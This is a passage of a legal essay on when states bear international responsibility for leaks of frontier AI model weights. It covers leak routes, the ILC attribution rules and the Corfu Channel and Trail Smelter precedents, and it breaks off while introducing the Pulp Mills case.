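# State responsibility under international law for leaks of frontier model weights

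## Model weights, how they leak, and when a state answers for harm

The international law of state responsibility determines when one state has wronged another and what it then owes. Firms that build the most capable AI models store the product of training in large files of numbers called weights. Hackers may steal these files, an insider may pass them on, or the firm may release them by mistake, and whoever obtains them may then use them in ways that harm people in other countries. No international court or tribunal has decided whether a state must answer for harm from weights that one of its firms lost. The general rules on responsibility are largely settled, but applying them to AI is new, and extending them to leaked weights means arguing by analogy from older disputes about sea mines, smelter smoke and river pollution. International rules written specifically for weights are so far only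 proposals.

### What the files are, and why one copy is enough

An AI model converts text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the results into the next piece of text. The program that lays out this calculation is fairly short. The model's ability comes from the values it multiplies by, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the output improves. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the LLaMA model that Meta offered to researchers in 2023 came in four sizes, ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

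Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose five-level scale for protecting weights the industry now widely uses, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Prices have changed since 2024, but at that rate GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Rebuilding such a model requires the data, computing power and research behind it, while someone who holds the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which RAND thinks they might be able to work out from the weights.

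However, running a model that fills terabytes takes substantial hardware, so a copy is worth far more to a government or a well-funded gang than to someone with only a laptop. A copy also loses value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief therefore gains only a temporary lead, because honest competitors can later match the stolen model with less computing power than its maker used.

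Weights are easy to confuse with a firm's know-how, which is harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a firm can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. An engineer can also pass on a technique in conversation, but could not memorise 65 billion numbers. Legally, this counts against the party that lost the weights, because one can reasonably expect people to secure a single file.

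Most people use frontier models through an interface. The user sends a question, and the firm runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answer. The firm can log what the user asks, refuse to answer, or close the account. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine, and the new holder can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

A developer with only interface access to a stronger model can still imitate it through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The imitation has its own weights, and the original files never leave the firm that developed the model.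 Distillation is therefore not a leak in the sense used here, though it may justify other complaints.

A leak is also permanent, because copying a file leaves the original in place and takes almost no effort, so the number of copies soon becomes unknowable. Very large files are usually shared by torrent, in which each person who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. A court can order a named person to delete a copy, but it cannot find the copies it does not know about, and a holder who plans to misuse the model is the least likely to obey. RAND likewise concludes that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no further value. Any care the law requires therefore has to be taken before the leak.

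### Theft, insiders and carelessness

Outsiders can steal weights by hacking or by gaining physical access to the machines. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights in either way. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a government that had succeeded would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

There are reasons to think a state could steal frontier model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that RAND placed both companies at or just below the third of its five security levels, which is enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the story. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats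 state attackers with novel techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and says that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, would have the firms cut systems off from outside networks and restrict staff access, which could slow their research.

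In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Although this incident involved testers and code rather than weights, a claimant could still argue that the state of origin, meaning the state under whose jurisdiction the firm held the weights, should have heeded such an incident as a warning of how close outsiders can get.

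Insiders have already leaked model weights, but hackers are not known to have stolen any. In January 2024, a model named Miqu-1-70B appeared on the message board 4chan. In most of the early tests that The Decoder describes, it matched or beat the best model that the French firm Mistral had openly released. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. The files contained an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. They were quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the numbers to save space, and they carried a watermark. A watermark can help a firm trace a copy to the customer who received it, but it cannot help the firm recover the copy.

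The leaker in that case did not work for Mistral. Firms give weights to customers, cloud providers and research partners, sometimes in other countries, and those organisations' employees may be able to leak them too. "Insider" therefore has to include anyone with authorised access, and that person may be in a different state from the developer.

Carelessness is harder to illustrate, because there seems to be no well-documented case of a leading developer publishing its weights purely by accident. The closest case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which is hard to classify. Meta had given the full weights to outside researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March 2023 someone posted a download link on 4chan, and torrents multiplied. Fortune (2023) reported that within days anyone could download the model, modify it and use it however they liked. CyberScoop did not name the leaker. If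 an approved researcher posted the link, this was an insider leak. If someone lied to get approval, it looks more like theft, and Meta did say that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process". In either case, a claimant could also argue that Meta was careless to give complete copies to so many outsiders. Meta defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

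Which route a leak took depends partly on whose conduct one examines, so lawyers on opposite sides will describe the same leak differently. A firm that deliberately publishes its weights, making an open-weight model, has clearly not leaked them, because it chose to give up control. Its state may face separate questions about allowing the release.

RAND cited press reports of both episodes when it wrote that the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. No state brought an international claim against the United States or France over either episode. The episodes show how fast weights spread, but they provide very little legal precedent.

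### What makes a state responsible

The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves, but courts and governments accept much of their content as custom, which is law that arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

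Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A state is therefore not responsible for a leak, however harmful, if the only conduct involved belongs to a private company or if the state met all its international obligations.

A state acts only through people, so international law needs rules of attribution to identify whose behaviour counts as the state's own. That behaviour includes omissions, and the International Law Commission observes that claims over omissions are at least as numerous as claims over positive acts. It gives the example of the Tehran hostages case of 1980, in which the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because its authorities "failed to take appropriate steps" to protect the US embassy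 and its staff. A claim over leaked weights would probably also allege an omission, namely that officials never required the firm to secure the files or never checked whether it had.

Whether a state has committed a breach depends on primary rules, which impose duties on states, such as the duty to let ships through a certain canal or to keep poison out of a shared river. Secondary rules determine whether the conduct was the state's, what it must repair if it breaks a primary rule, and who may complain. The Articles contain only secondary rules, so none of the 59 imposes a duty to guard model weights or anything else. The duty must come from a treaty, custom or some other binding commitment, and it must have bound the state at the time of the conduct.

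Whether a claimant must prove damage depends on the primary rule, meaning the obligation the state is accused of breaching, rather than on the general law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission illustrates this with a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach at once, even if nobody can show a loss. Similarly, if a treaty required states to legislate for the security of model weights, a state that failed to do so would be in breach before any leak. A duty to prevent serious harm abroad, however, might well be breached only if the harm occurs. The primary rule also determines whether the state must have known of the danger or been negligent.

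A state cannot use its own law as a defence. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. When Germany refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal and pleaded its own neutrality orders, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1923 that those orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles. So a state of origin cannot defeat a well-founded claim by showing that its statutes let the firm store weights however it liked. The same principle also limits claimants, because a firm's breach of a domestic security rule, or even the state's failure to enforce it, is not automatically an international wrong.

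An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a certain outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires proper efforts, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben"*, a 1988 case about demonstrators in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had to take reasonable measures to let a lawful protest proceed peacefully, but could not guarantee that it would. If the duty concerning weights is also an obligation of conduct, a state that seriously supervised its firms has not breached it when an exceptionally skilled attack still succeeds, whereas under an obligation of result the leak alone would be a breach.

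The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is less clear in practice than in theory. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to be present at one's own trial as requiring a result, but then asked what more Italy could have done to secure it. A claimant would therefore be unwise to rely entirely on how an obligation is classified.

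The rules above cover responsibility for wrongful acts. States sometimes owe money without having done anything unlawful, as when a government takes private property for a public purpose and must compensate the owner. The International Law Commission classes this duty to pay as a primary obligation, so the state commits a wrong only if it fails to pay. States could agree to pay for harm from leaked weights regardless of how careful they had been, but that would require a new rule.

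### The missing treaty, and the order of a claim

No treaty in force appears to explicitly require states to guard model weights. The international texts on AI risk that RAND cited in 2024, the Bletchley Declaration and a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, are political statements and create no such duty. A treaty concluded after a leak would not ordinarily help that leak's victims, because the obligation must already have bound the state when the leak occurred. For now, a claimant has to rely on general custom or on a treaty written for another purpose.

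Suppose a firm in state A keeps its weights on a badly guarded server. Agents of state B copy them. A criminal gang later gets hold of a copy and uses the model to shut down hospitals in state C. B is the acquiring state, and C could pursue it separately, since more than one state can be responsible for the same injury. Against A, the state of origin, C's lawyers would have to answer these questions in turn, and a failure on any of the first four would normally sink the claim for the hospitals' losses:

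1. Whose conduct is C complaining about: the firm's choice of server, or A's failure to supervise the firm?
2. What obligation did A owe to C when the weights leaked, and where does it come from?
3. How much care did that obligation require, given what A knew or should have known, and did A fall short?
4. Did A's failure cause the shutdowns, when B's agents and the gang both acted in between?
5. What can C still ask for, if nobody can retrieve the copies?
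6. Has A accepted the authority of any court or tribunal to hear the claim, and if it has not, what may C lawfully do on its own?

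## Separating the state's own conduct from the firm's

In the hospital example, the firm in state A chose the badly guarded server. International law rarely treats such a choice as the state's own act, so state C's lawyers would usually have to address what A's officials did. The International Law Commission notes that the law could in theory have made a state answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. Instead, the law limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and treats people who act on their own account as separate from it.

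The rule that a state is not automatically responsible for private conduct is at least a century old. In 1923, after the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission were murdered on Greek soil, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the criminal to justice. By the same reasoning, a developer's weak passwords are not an act of the state in which it operates. The Articles on State Responsibility list the only exceptions, apart from special undertakings by a state, such as a treaty promise to answer for its firms.

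### Copies in government hands

Article 4 attributes to a state whatever its organs do in an official capacity. Legislatures, ministries, courts, provinces and junior staff all count, and a government cannot avoid the rule by giving an agency separate legal personality. If a technician at a government laboratory leaves a copy of a model's weights on a public server, that mistake is the state's conduct, whether or not any minister knew. C would still have to show that the mistake breached an obligation owed to C, but it would not have to argue about how the state supervised a private firm.

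Some government laboratories are harder to classify. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, but a contractor runs it. If the contractor's employees lost a copy of the weights, C would have to argue that the laboratory is in practice a state organ, or else rely on the rules for private bodies.

A public agency that tests models before release is also an organ of the state, so the state is responsible for how the agency stores any weights the firm gives it. An agency that tests only through an interface holds no weights and cannot lose them. Governments that ask for full copies therefore take on a legal exposure that they could avoid by testing through an interface.

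Agencies sometimes lend each other staff. Article 6 covers an organ that one state places at another's disposal, and makes the receiving state responsible for its conduct. In the leading case, *Chevreau* (1931), a British consul in Persia who was temporarily in charge of the French consulate lost some papers in his care. The arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role. A third state with a complaint would have had to bring it against France. But Article 6 applies only when the borrowed organ works under the exclusive direction of the receiving state, so it does not cover ordinary joint testing.

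If an official leaks the weights on purpose, the state answers for it under Article 7 provided that the official was acting in an official capacity, even if the leak exceeded the official's authority or broke orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status and used means available to them because of it.

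An official who copies weights with a government login and sells them has also used means that the state provided. However, the International Law Commission confines Article 7 to people "purportedly or apparently carrying out their official functions", and someone who secretly copies a file is not presenting himself to anyone as acting for the state. A tribunal could decide either way. C's case would be stronger if the leak required an official act, such as signing off a transfer to an outside partner. Bribery by a foreign government would not automatically excuse the official's own state, since in the Commission's view Article 7 also governs that state's responsibility towards third parties. Even when an official acts privately, a speaker noted in a debate recorded by the United Nations, the state may be responsible for other organs' failure to prevent or punish the act.

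### Contractors, licences and shareholdings

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Adapting a model for a ministry, as a defence contractor might, is more like selling tickets, because supplying a product, even to an army, is not an exercise of governmental authority. A leak might be attributable to the state if the law put the firm in charge of a public function, such as deciding who may receive weights that a treaty or national law requires firms to protect, and the leak came from a mistake in that function.

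A licence does not bring a developer under Article 5 either, because the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. Permission to run a regulated business is not that kind of authorisation.

A state shareholding also does not by itself make a company's conduct attributable to the state, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owners. In *SEDCO v. National Iranian Oil Company* (1987), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Other tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where evidence showed that the state had used its control to achieve a particular result. A government could therefore own every share in a developer without being responsible for a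 leak. Its legal position would be weaker if its representatives on the board had ordered the firm to move the weights to a cheaper and less secure host.

That order could also bring the case within Article 8, which attributes private conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct C complains about. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force that depended heavily on it. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' violations, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

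In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by financing and equipping a force and helping to plan and supervise its operations. The International Law Commission points out that the chamber was trying an individual and deciding which rules of war applied, so state responsibility was not the issue before it.

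The International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called *Bosnia Genocide*. It found that the Srebrenica massacre of 1995 was genocide. But, as Dworkin (2007) reports in *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide*, it did not find enough evidence that the Bosnian Serb killers had acted under Serbia's control or direction. It did hold Serbia responsible for its own failure to prevent the genocide.

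If financing an army does not establish effective control, being a developer's largest customer will not either. C would have to show that officials directed how the firm handled the weights. Suppose a ministry orders a defence contractor to install a copy on a particular military network, the contractor warns that the network is insecure, and thieves take the copy from there. Article 8 probably covers that, but probably not a contract that requires adequate security and leaves the details to the contractor, because a state that gives lawful instructions does not normally assume the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

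The ministry's own decisions in drafting the contract are still acts of a state organ. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility while developing or buying military AI, before anyone deploys it, if it fails to ensure that the system complies with the state's international obligations. Applying this to the security of stored weights extends Boutin's argument.

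### Adopting what others did

Under Article 11, conduct becomes the state's own if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. Approval alone is not normally enough. In the Tehran hostages case, Iran's leaders endorsed the militants' occupation of the US embassy and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this decision turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran.

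A state of origin has little reason to adopt its firm's leak as its own, but it could do so by accident. Article 11 can also cover a state that clearly accepts responsibility for conduct it deplored and tried to prevent, so an official apology would need careful wording.

The article matters more for a government that obtains weights from freelance hackers. Praising the hackers would not make the theft the government's own conduct. Taking and using the copy would be stronger evidence of adoption, but it is unclear whether that would be enough, because the theft would already be over, whereas the hostages in Tehran remained captive under government policy.

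### Blaming the state for its own inaction

Most claims against A would not rely on these exceptions. C would accept that the leak was the work of the firm or the thief, and complain instead that A's officials failed to regulate or inspect the firm, or to warn it of a theft they knew was planned. Legislatures, regulators and intelligence services are all state organs, so Article 4 attributes their inaction to A. A federal state also answers for its component states, so the United States could not defend a claim by blaming a Californian regulator.

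Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, defend this reasoning for cyber operations generally. Scholars disagree about what attributing an omission requires. Pierre d'Argent and Alexia de Vaucleroy think it is enough to identify which state had the duty to act. Samantha Besson objects that this conflates attribution with breach. Schmid and Erceiş keep the two steps separate, as Besson wants, but argue that attribution is easy because Article 4 always applies. If a state had to take certain measures and nobody took them, its organs must have failed to act. In a case about leaked weights, separating the steps stops a claimant from inferring that a state broke the law just because the leak happened there.

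Governments have been less clear on the point. Schmid and Erceiş examined 15 states' statements in a 2021 United Nations compendium on international law in cyberspace. Nine mentioned omissions and relied on the Articles, but the statements mostly dealt with who had carried out an attack. Due diligence is the care a state must take to keep people and firms under its control from harming other states. Estonia described it as particularly relevant when "state responsibility cannot be established", but Schmid and Erceiş reply that failing to exercise due diligence is itself a ground of state responsibility. They also object to calling this responsibility "indirect", because the word wrongly suggests that the state is taking the blame for the hacker.

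The International Law Commission reads *Corfu Channel* (1949) in the same way. Albania had failed to warn the United Kingdom about mines that a third state had laid in Albanian waters. The Commission describes Albania's responsibility as "original", meaning that it did not derive from the wrongfulness of the other state's conduct.

Under this route, C does not have to prove who stole the weights, which may be impossible when attackers work through proxies. A is responsible for the measures it failed to take, not for attacking the hospitals. But the claim fails unless A owed C a duty to act, and Schmid and Erceiş regard the scope of that duty as the main difficulty.

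### The state that stole the weights

If state B's intelligence officers copied the weights, attribution is simple in principle because they are organs of the state. If B used private hackers, the claimant would have to prove that B instructed, directed or controlled them. Either way, the claimant must also identify a rule that the theft broke, and the traditional view is that espionage does not in itself violate international law. The main candidate is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory.

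Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, applies the competing views of sovereignty to stolen weights:

- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another's territory is a breach. On this view, the theft is unlawful as soon as B's agents get in. Austria's 2024 position also covers industrial cyber espionage.
- The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by legal experts, requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Most Western states take a similar view. Copying weights would usually cause none of these, since the original model keeps working.
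- The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion, and secretly copying a file does not force a government to change any decision. The United States has avoided committing itself.

Kurosaki argues that custom is moving towards the first view, and that states which treat weights as national security assets will find it increasingly attractive. He contrasts the theft of weights with the 2015 theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China, but a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the operation "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki considers weights different because they are a capability, whereas the personnel records were only information about one.

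That is a good reason for states to change the law, but weaker evidence that they have changed it. The African Union's position carries weight because it speaks for 55 states, but custom also depends on the practice and legal views of the states most affected, and the United States, home to several leading developers, has not accepted the rule. For now, a tribunal could reasonably decide either way. The United States would be in an awkward position as a claimant, because it would have to rely on a rule that it has avoided endorsing so that it can protect its own intelligence operations.

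Even if B's theft was unlawful because it violated A's sovereignty, C cannot base its claim for the hospitals on that breach. C would need to find a duty that B owed to C. Attribution, though, would be easier for C to establish against B than against A, because B's copy is in government hands. If B's agency sells it to the gang or carelessly loses it, that is B's own conduct under Article 4. How a tribunal would divide the loss between A and B is a separate problem.

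### Helping another state do wrong

Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful and intend to facilitate it, and the act must also be wrongful if committed by the assisting state. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential to it.

A negligent state of origin would not meet these conditions, because it did not intend to help anyone. Article 16 also covers only assistance to other states, so it does not apply to a state that helps a criminal gang. It could apply if state D lent B a data centre to run the stolen model, knowing that B planned to attack C's hospitals and intending to help. It could also apply if A's government deliberately gave weights to an ally for an unlawful attack, although that would be a transfer rather than a leak.

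Helping B to steal the weights is a harder case, because a state is responsible for assisting an act only if the act itself is wrongful. Libya accused the United Kingdom of sharing responsibility for the 1986 US air raid on Tripoli by letting American aircraft use British bases. The United Kingdom replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. A state that helped B could similarly reply that espionage is lawful. The International Court of Justice might never settle the dispute, because it will not rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to judge the conduct of another state that has not consented to the case.

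## Finding a duty in Corfu Channel, Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills

C's lawyers would almost certainly cite Corfu Channel, Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills, which concerned sea mines, smelter fumes and a pulp mill, to show that A's officials had a duty to act. In all three, the tribunals accepted that a state can owe other states a duty concerning a danger that someone else created. But the facts were very different from a file leak, and each defendant state had conceded much of the duty before the ruling. C would therefore be asking a court to go further than these decisions did.

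### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, along a route in Albanian waters. The Royal Navy had swept the route for mines in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and considered it safe. Near the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* struck another while towing it. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 recently laid moored mines there.

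In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the United Kingdom gave the International Court of Justice three accounts of Albania's responsibility for a minefield. The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself. The United Kingdom offered no evidence for this, and Albania replied that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers in the port of Šibenik shortly before the explosions. Even after sending two naval experts to Šibenik to check, the Court held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty. It never established who laid the mines. The United Kingdom won on its third argument, that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever laid it.

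In Corfu Channel, the Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines because they lay in its waters. A state's control over its territory does not alone prove that it knew, or should have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. However, a state asked for an explanation cannot simply plead ignorance, and may have to give some account of its inquiries. Because exclusive control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct evidence, the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

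Albania's behaviour supplied part of the proof. It had been watching the strait closely since at least May 1946, when one of its coastal batteries fired towards two British cruisers, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested strongly about the British sweep but not about the minelaying, although mines laid without its consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. It held no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

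The rest of the proof concerned what the lookouts could see and hear. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts had a blacked-out motor vessel sail past an Albanian lookout post, with Albanian officials present. Observers at the post saw the vessel clearly and heard its engine at 1,800 metres. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

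Because Albania knew about the mines, it had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. The International Court of Justice based these duties on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and "every State's obligation not to allow knowingly its ..." for acts that infringe other states' rights. It did not rely on the 1907 Hague Convention on mines, which applied only in wartime. A general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid the night before the explosions. But a lookout reported the British ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody tried to warn them. According to the Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), 45 officers and sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5 and found that it owed compensation.

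Albania's lawyers had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn shipping. The parties mainly disputed whether it had known, so the Court did not have to justify the duty to a state that denied it.

C can cite the judgment to argue that a state that knows of a danger on its territory to other states must warn those it can still reach, and that a claimant may prove this knowledge by inference. Suppose A's intelligence service learned on Monday that someone had copied the weights, and the gang attacked on Friday. A warning could not have recovered the file, but C's hospitals could have used the four days to fix known weaknesses or disconnect vital equipment.

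C would also face the United Kingdom's difficulty with evidence, since A would hold all the server logs, inspection reports and intelligence files. A's behaviour after the theft could help to show what it knew. If A's officials had quietly told their own hospitals to prepare for attacks but told nobody abroad, a court could reasonably infer that they knew of the theft. Silence alone would prove less than it did in Albania's case, because the minelayers had to work for two hours in front of lookout posts, whereas a thief copying a file may look like any other user of the network.

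In November 1946, the United Kingdom swept the Corfu Channel for mines against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The Court rejected this justification and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, yet it relied on what the sweep had found. If C broke into A's networks to find out how the weights got out, a court might likewise use the results and still hold C responsible for the intrusion, at least if it took the stricter view of sovereignty in cyberspace.

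The two cases differ most in the kind of danger. Moored mines stay where they are, so a captain who knows about them can choose another route, and the Albanian lookouts could see which ships were at risk. A copied file can be anywhere. Its victims may not be identifiable for months, and a general announcement that a capable model has leaked may give a hospital administrator little to act on. The mines also exploded in Albanian waters, whereas the gang might run the stolen model in a country unconnected to A. A would argue that nobody used its territory against C, and that the only wrong committed there was a theft from one of its own firms.

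*Corfu Channel* also does little to help C with the badly guarded server. The Court faulted Albania for failing to warn of a danger it knew about, and did not hold that Albania should have patrolled its waters better. If A knew nothing until the hospitals shut down, C needs other authority for a duty to supervise the firm beforehand.

### The smelter at Trail

A private company caused the harm in *Trail Smelter*. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company processed lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. It built two 409-foot chimneys, in 1925 and 1927, and greatly increased production. Its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to about 10,000 in 1930, and the fumes damaged land in Washington State.

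At first the company dealt with the farmers directly. After a formal complaint in 1926, it investigated, accepted that it was causing damage and paid several of them. The settlements stopped around 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the two governments had taken up the matter. A joint commission reported in 1931, the United States complained in 1933 that the damage was continuing, and in 1935 the governments signed a convention that sent the dispute to three arbitrators.

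*Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941), in the United Nations' series of arbitral awards (UNRIAA), contains the arbitrators' awards of 1938 and 1941. In the convention, Canada had agreed to pay for all damage before 1932. The arbitrators had to decide whether damage had continued after that and, if so, whether the smelter should have to stop causing it. They observed that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. The United States therefore never had to argue that a government is responsible for what a private smelter does, and having to make that kind of argument is the first obstacle C would meet.

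In 1938 the arbitrators found that damage had continued after 1931. In 1941 they found no damage since October 1937, but they still had to decide how the smelter could operate in future. They knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, or even on water pollution. They quoted Professor Eagleton, who had written in 1928 that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. Canada did not question that principle. The arbitrators thought the difficulty was usually in deciding what counts as an injurious act, and C would have the same difficulty in showing that careless storage of a file counts.

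To answer the question for fumes, they borrowed mainly from the United States Supreme Court's decisions in disputes involving American states:

- Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a river that flows into the Mississippi, partly because Missouri followed the same practice itself.
- New York failed against New Jersey over the pollution of New York Bay, because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the plans would do any harm.
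- Georgia succeeded against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying its forests, although the eventual order only required a material reduction in the likely damage.

The Trail Smelter tribunal also considered a Swiss case about a shooting range that endangered the neighbouring canton. The Swiss court declined to require the removal of every danger, and held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. State A could use this reasoning to argue that it owed State C no stricter security for the weights than it required to protect its own people.

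The arbitrators concluded from these materials that a state may not use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. They held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter".

Read alone, that last phrase would make Canada answerable for everything the company did, which is not how attribution works. The phrase makes more sense alongside the next sentence, where the arbitrators wrote that, apart from the convention, the Canadian government had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct complied with the rule. C should therefore cite the award for A's duty to control the firm, not as authority for treating the firm's conduct as A's own.

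A's lawyers would attack the award as a precedent. A memorandum for a student moot court from ILSA, the International Law Students Association, lists among the serious objections to *Trail Smelter* that Canada had already accepted liability in the convention. This is a good objection to the ruling on past damage but has less force against the ruling on the future, because the convention left open whether the smelter had to stop and told the arbitrators to apply American and international law. They needed a rule to decide that question, and they described Canada's duty as existing apart from the convention. The award is still a weaker precedent than it looks, because Canada had not disputed the general principle and the arbitrators heard no argument against it.

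The award would help C because the arbitrators did not ask whether Canada had supervised the company with reasonable care. They ordered the smelter to refrain from causing any damage in Washington State of a kind that American courts would compensate between private parties. If the same approach applied to leaks of weights, C could win by proving serious harm, however conscientious A's regulator had been. The International Court of Justice moved away from that approach in the pulp mills case.

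Trail Smelter resembles a leak economically as well as legally. A lawful business made money on one side of a border while some of the harm it caused fell on the other, and only the government on the profitable side could regulate it. A state is in much the same position as Canada was if its developers earn large sums from a model while people elsewhere bear part of the risk of its theft.

The physical facts are much less alike. A smelter discharges fumes every day, so the two governments could install automatic recorders along the valley and compare the readings with the wind and the condition of the crops. Scientists then tested ways of controlling the smelter during the growing seasons of 1938 to 1940, before the arbitrators' final ruling. According to UNRIAA, the company had already cut its emissions by installing plants to capture the sulphur. All of this was possible because someone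 could still prevent each new day's fumes. Once model weights have leaked, stricter supervision of the firm can only prevent the next leak.

Unlike the fumes that damaged crops in Trail Smelter, leaked weights cause harm only if someone chooses to run the model. If a gang used them to shut down hospitals, the harm would easily meet the tribunal's requirement of "serious consequence". Its requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" would be harder to meet, because the gang might have done the same damage with an open-weight model.

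### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, governs how the two countries use it and gives a central role to a joint commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. Uruguay approved two pulp mills on its bank near Fray Bentos. According to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, work on one began in November 2005, but its Spanish sponsors abandoned it the following September. The firm Botnia completed the other, a few kilometres downstream, and it began operating in November 2007. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describes the Botnia mill as one of the largest in the world and notes that Uruguay authorised it over Argentina's strenuous objections.

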